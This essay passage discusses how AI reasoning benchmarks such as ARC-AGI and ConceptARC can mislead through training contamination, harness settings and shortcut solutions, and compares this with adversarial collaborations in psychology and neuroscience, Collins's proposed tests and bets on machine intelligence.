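Keeping a test's puzzles hidden stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still train on millions of similar puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a developer could have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train the model on those that pass and repeat the process. The foundation believes that training of this kind, deliberate or not, raised scores on the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test.

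Its evidence is a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. Models receive the grids as numbers, and ARC has a standard code that assigns each number a colour, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. Gemini used this code although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. It had clearly seen ARC material before, but that doesn't show that practice produced its answers, because a model that recognises the format may still have to solve the problems.

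Changing the numbers that stand for the colours is a better check, because those numbers are arbitrary and a solver who has found the rule shouldn't need the usual ones. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) mention their preliminary experiments, which suggest that models have adapted to the standard numbers in the first two versions.

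For the third version, the foundation built games instead of puzzles. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a few possible actions, and must work out the rules and the aim. The 25 public games are easier than the 110 hidden ones and deliberately different from them, so practising on the public games should help less. This fixes the fault the foundation had found in the earlier versions.

### A player that forgot its plans

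In ARC-AGI-3, players get more credit for using fewer moves. If a typical successful person takes h moves to finish a level and the model takes a, the model's score is essentially (h/a)². A model that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person would score well below 100%, and OpenAI estimates 48% on the public games.

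OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company blames the software that connected the model to the games. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again without its earlier plans. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

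OpenAI looked for a fault because the low score surprised it, and it might not have looked if the score had been high. But anyone can see from the software that it discarded the model's reasoning, whatever they think of the model. People who play the games remember their plans, so keeping the reasoning also made the conditions for people and the model more alike. Chollet accepted much of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would allow general settings that every customer can use and that were not developed for ARC, but not software that contains knowledge of the test.

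The foundation had good reason to exclude such software. With a program written by researchers who had studied three of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The program evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games, whereas keeping the model's reasoning doesn't supply one.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning. With the second, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learnt to finish the games, and it acknowledges that they didn't. It now publishes both scores with the conditions labelled, so people can agree on what the model did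 even if they disagree about which condition is fairer.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

A hidden puzzle can also have an unintended solution. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues looked for such solutions using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid, then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

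In one puzzle the solver has to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colours and chose the one with the second-lowest code number. This happened to give the right answer, though it didn't take the colour's position into account.

By the usual measure, o3 slightly outscored people, getting 75.6% of the grids right against their 73%. Mitchell reports that when models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people about 90%. In the published study, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

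The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. People definitely stated the intended rule for only 74% of them. Leaving out the unclassified answers gives 74/81, or 91%, which is presumably the source of the 90% figure. If most of the unclassified rules were not the intended ones, people would have done little better than o3. That seems unlikely, since an unclear sentence is often a clumsy description of the right idea, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

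People also saw colours while the models saw numbers, so a person could not have based a rule on the second-lowest code number. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would use the same shortcuts. They did find that the models' stated rules matched the models' answers in over 90% of the cases examined. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, though a model could still write a rule to fit an answer it had reached some other way.

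When the models had to work from pictures, grid accuracy underestimated their ability instead. Only 29.2% of o3's grids were correct, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often gave the right rule but produced the wrong grid, for instance one of the wrong size. A method that can raise the estimate of a model's ability as well as lower it is easier to trust than one that can only lower it.

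### Learning from a test or moving the standard

Optimists often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, and ConceptARC might look like an example. Mitchell (2023) used it in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* to argue that a large gap remained between people and GPT-4. Once o3 matched people's accuracy, her group turned to examining the rules behind the answers.

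Test designers have to be able to change their minds, since the first version of a test usually has faults that only appear in use. They are learning from the old test if they can show what was wrong with it without pointing to a machine having passed it. If they can't, they may still build a harder test, but the old result should keep the meaning they gave it in advance. They are moving the standard if they withdraw that meaning only because a machine has passed.

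By this rule, the ConceptARC study counts as learning. Choosing a colour by its code number is a fault anyone can recognise, and the study applied the same check to people. But consistency requires applying that check to old failures too. In 2023, GPT-4 may have found some of the intended rules and then drawn the wrong grid, as o3 did when given the tasks as pictures.

ARC's record is more mixed. Chollet gave o3 credit at once, and the foundation still describes o3's result as the arrival of real, if limited, fluid intelligence in language models. But descriptions of what ARC measures have become successively more modest. Chollet wrote in 2019 that it could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". ARC Prize's older *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* page says that the first version measured "basic fluid intelligence", and the current *Leaderboard* says that the first two versions measured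 the "passive" kind.

The word "passive" has some justification, because models that could infer a rule from examples did very badly when they had to explore a game for themselves. Nobody could have known in 2019 that models would have the first ability without the second. But some of the low scores may have been due to software that discarded the models' plans. The foundation would have a stronger case for the new description if it retested the same models with their reasoning preserved.

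The foundation said beforehand that even a perfect score on the third version would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it is not moving the standard when it declines to call Astra AGI. But this also means that no score could have settled whether Astra is AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", which would allow new versions to continue forever.

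Chollet has elsewhere suggested that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This commits him to a stopping point, but the next version of ARC-AGI may not fit it. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people can't solve it easily either, a low score for AI won't show the gap Chollet described.

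### Opponents who design a test together

The rule depends on someone writing down beforehand what a pass would mean, and a designer who favours one side may write a definition the other side never accepted. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design the test together, often with a neutral referee, and agree in advance which results would count against each side.

In an early example from 1988, Miriam Erez and Gary Latham disagreed about whether people try harder to reach goals that they helped to set. Erez had found that they do, and Latham had found that it makes no difference. With Edwin Locke, a friend of both, as referee, they designed four experiments and traced most of the disagreement to the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained the goals they assigned and encouraged people to reach them, while Erez's had only announced them. Each had been right about their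 own experiment, but neither had thought their auxiliary assumption about how to assign goals was worth mentioning.

A larger collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium, tested two theories of consciousness and published its results in *Nature* in 2025. According to integrated information theory, being conscious depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and the theory's supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front, broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity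 with three methods.

| | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what the person sees | At the back; adding the front doesn't help | In the prefrontal cortex too | The front revealed the type of picture but not which way a face or object was turned |
| How activity changes over time | It lasts at the back as long as the picture does | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Lasting activity at the back; a burst at the front on appearance, but generally none on disappearance |
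| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between front and back |

Both theories had failed a prediction that their own supporters had approved, but neither side abandoned its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed the lasting activity at the back and suggested that the electrodes had been too sparse to pick up the synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory replied that people may not have consciously noticed the pictures vanishing, so there was no reason to expect a second burst. Relations outside the experiment worsened, and in September 2023, a few months after the first results came out, 124 researchers signed a letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

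This looks like the experimenter's regress again, because each side blamed the test for the result it disliked. But neither could deny that its theory had made the prediction, or complain that an opponent had designed an unfair experiment. Each had to name a condition that the experiment had not met, and other researchers can now repeat the test under those conditions, with denser electrodes or by asking people to press a button when the picture disappears.

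The psychologist Philip Tetlock and a colleague observe that such collaborations are easiest among people who already respect each other and agree about methods, who need them least. The dispute over Apple's puzzles suggests that even a brief collaboration would be useful. If Apple's researchers had shown their design to a critic first, the critic would probably have objected to the impossible river crossings and the limit on the length of answers. The researchers and the critic could also have agreed whether a program counted as a solution before they knew that models could write one.

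### Seventeen years of helpful triangles

Without such an agreement, opponents can still make progress by answering each other's experiments, but this may take a long time. Mitchell recommends an example from research on babies. In 2007, J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues staged a puppet show for infants in which a wooden circle with eyes tried to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

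In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top with the triangle's help, but not in the scenes with the square. When the group moved the bouncing to the square's scenes, the infants preferred the square, and when the circle bounced in both, they chose the two shapes about equally. Hamlin replied in 2015 that small differences in the new puppet show might have hidden what the circle was trying to do, which would have kept the infants from recognising help.

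Each side had named a specific difference and tested it, but a third group could have found another difference and run another experiment. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories, including Hamlin, published a replication whose procedure they had fixed in advance. The analysis covered 567 infants, some of whom saw a control version with a lifeless object in place of the climber. Among those who saw the climber being helped and hindered, 49.3% chose the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance.

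This is strong evidence against the original claim, partly because someone with good reason to want a different result helped choose the test. It doesn't show that babies never prefer helpers. The laboratories used videos so that every infant would see the same thing, and a defender could say that a live show holds a baby's attention better. Mitchell values the episode for the repeated attempts to find other explanations, which she thinks are rare in research on AI. Researchers who study language models can test other explanations faster, because they can rerun an experiment on the same model in an afternoon instead of recruiting infants through 37 laboratories.

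### Collins's test for machines

In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins proposed tests of machine intelligence that follow from his view that a language belongs to the community that speaks it. Its speakers constantly change how they use words, and nobody can write down all the rules, just as nobody could write down everything needed to build a TEA laser. People become fluent by spending time with fluent speakers. So Collins would test whether a machine can pass as a member of the community, with its members as judges.

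One of Collins's tests is editing. People constantly repair broken speech and writing, often without noticing, which requires knowing what the speaker or writer was trying to do. A copy editor corrects the spelling in "What a wierd day" but leaves it alone in "Children often write *wierd*", and no spelling rule separates the two cases. Collins also wants a much stricter version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and has to say which is which. The judges should know what they are looking for and have enough time to find it.

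Collins has tried this kind of test on people, including himself. In the 2000s he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine other physicists compared the answers. Seven could not tell who was the physicist, and two picked Collins. His group also found that colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, can pretend quite convincingly to see it. These experiments help calibrate the test because the researchers know who is pretending. If judges can't catch a pretender who has only read a little about the subject, the questions are too easy to use on a machine.

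Collins predicted that no computer would pass a severe test of this sort unless it was fully embedded in human society, and that gradually improving the methods of the time would not achieve this. His later paper *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* acknowledges that language models handle language startlingly well. But he argues that learning from the internet is different from growing up among people, and that this is why a model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. He allows that future systems might acquire something like an upbringing.

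Collins's work on experts makes this position harder to hold. He learnt to talk like a physicist entirely through conversation, without building a detector, and concluded that people can master a field's language without its practical skills. A language model also learns from language alone. Collins can answer that he talked with physicists for decades and they corrected him, whereas a model mostly learns from what strangers wrote to one another. That is a real difference, but if a model passed his strict test, he would have to either say that written language had embedded it in society after all or admit that his prediction was wrong, and it would be better to decide which before the test.

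### Bets about machine intelligence

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for stakes of $20,000, that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules are close to what Collins wants. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Kapor's reasons also resemble Collins's. He argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and a life among other people.

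In late 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, about whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Neither man could have known then how well AI would now be doing at the video games and the proofs.

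Both bets fix a date and a way to decide the winner, which most arguments about language models lack. But the loser only has to pay, not change his mind. Kapor has not promised to agree that a machine understands what it says if it passes the test, or Marcus that a system can reason if it does eight of the tasks. No one seems to have organised an adversarial collaboration on whether language models reason, in which leading sceptics and optimists approve the same test and say what they would conclude from each result.
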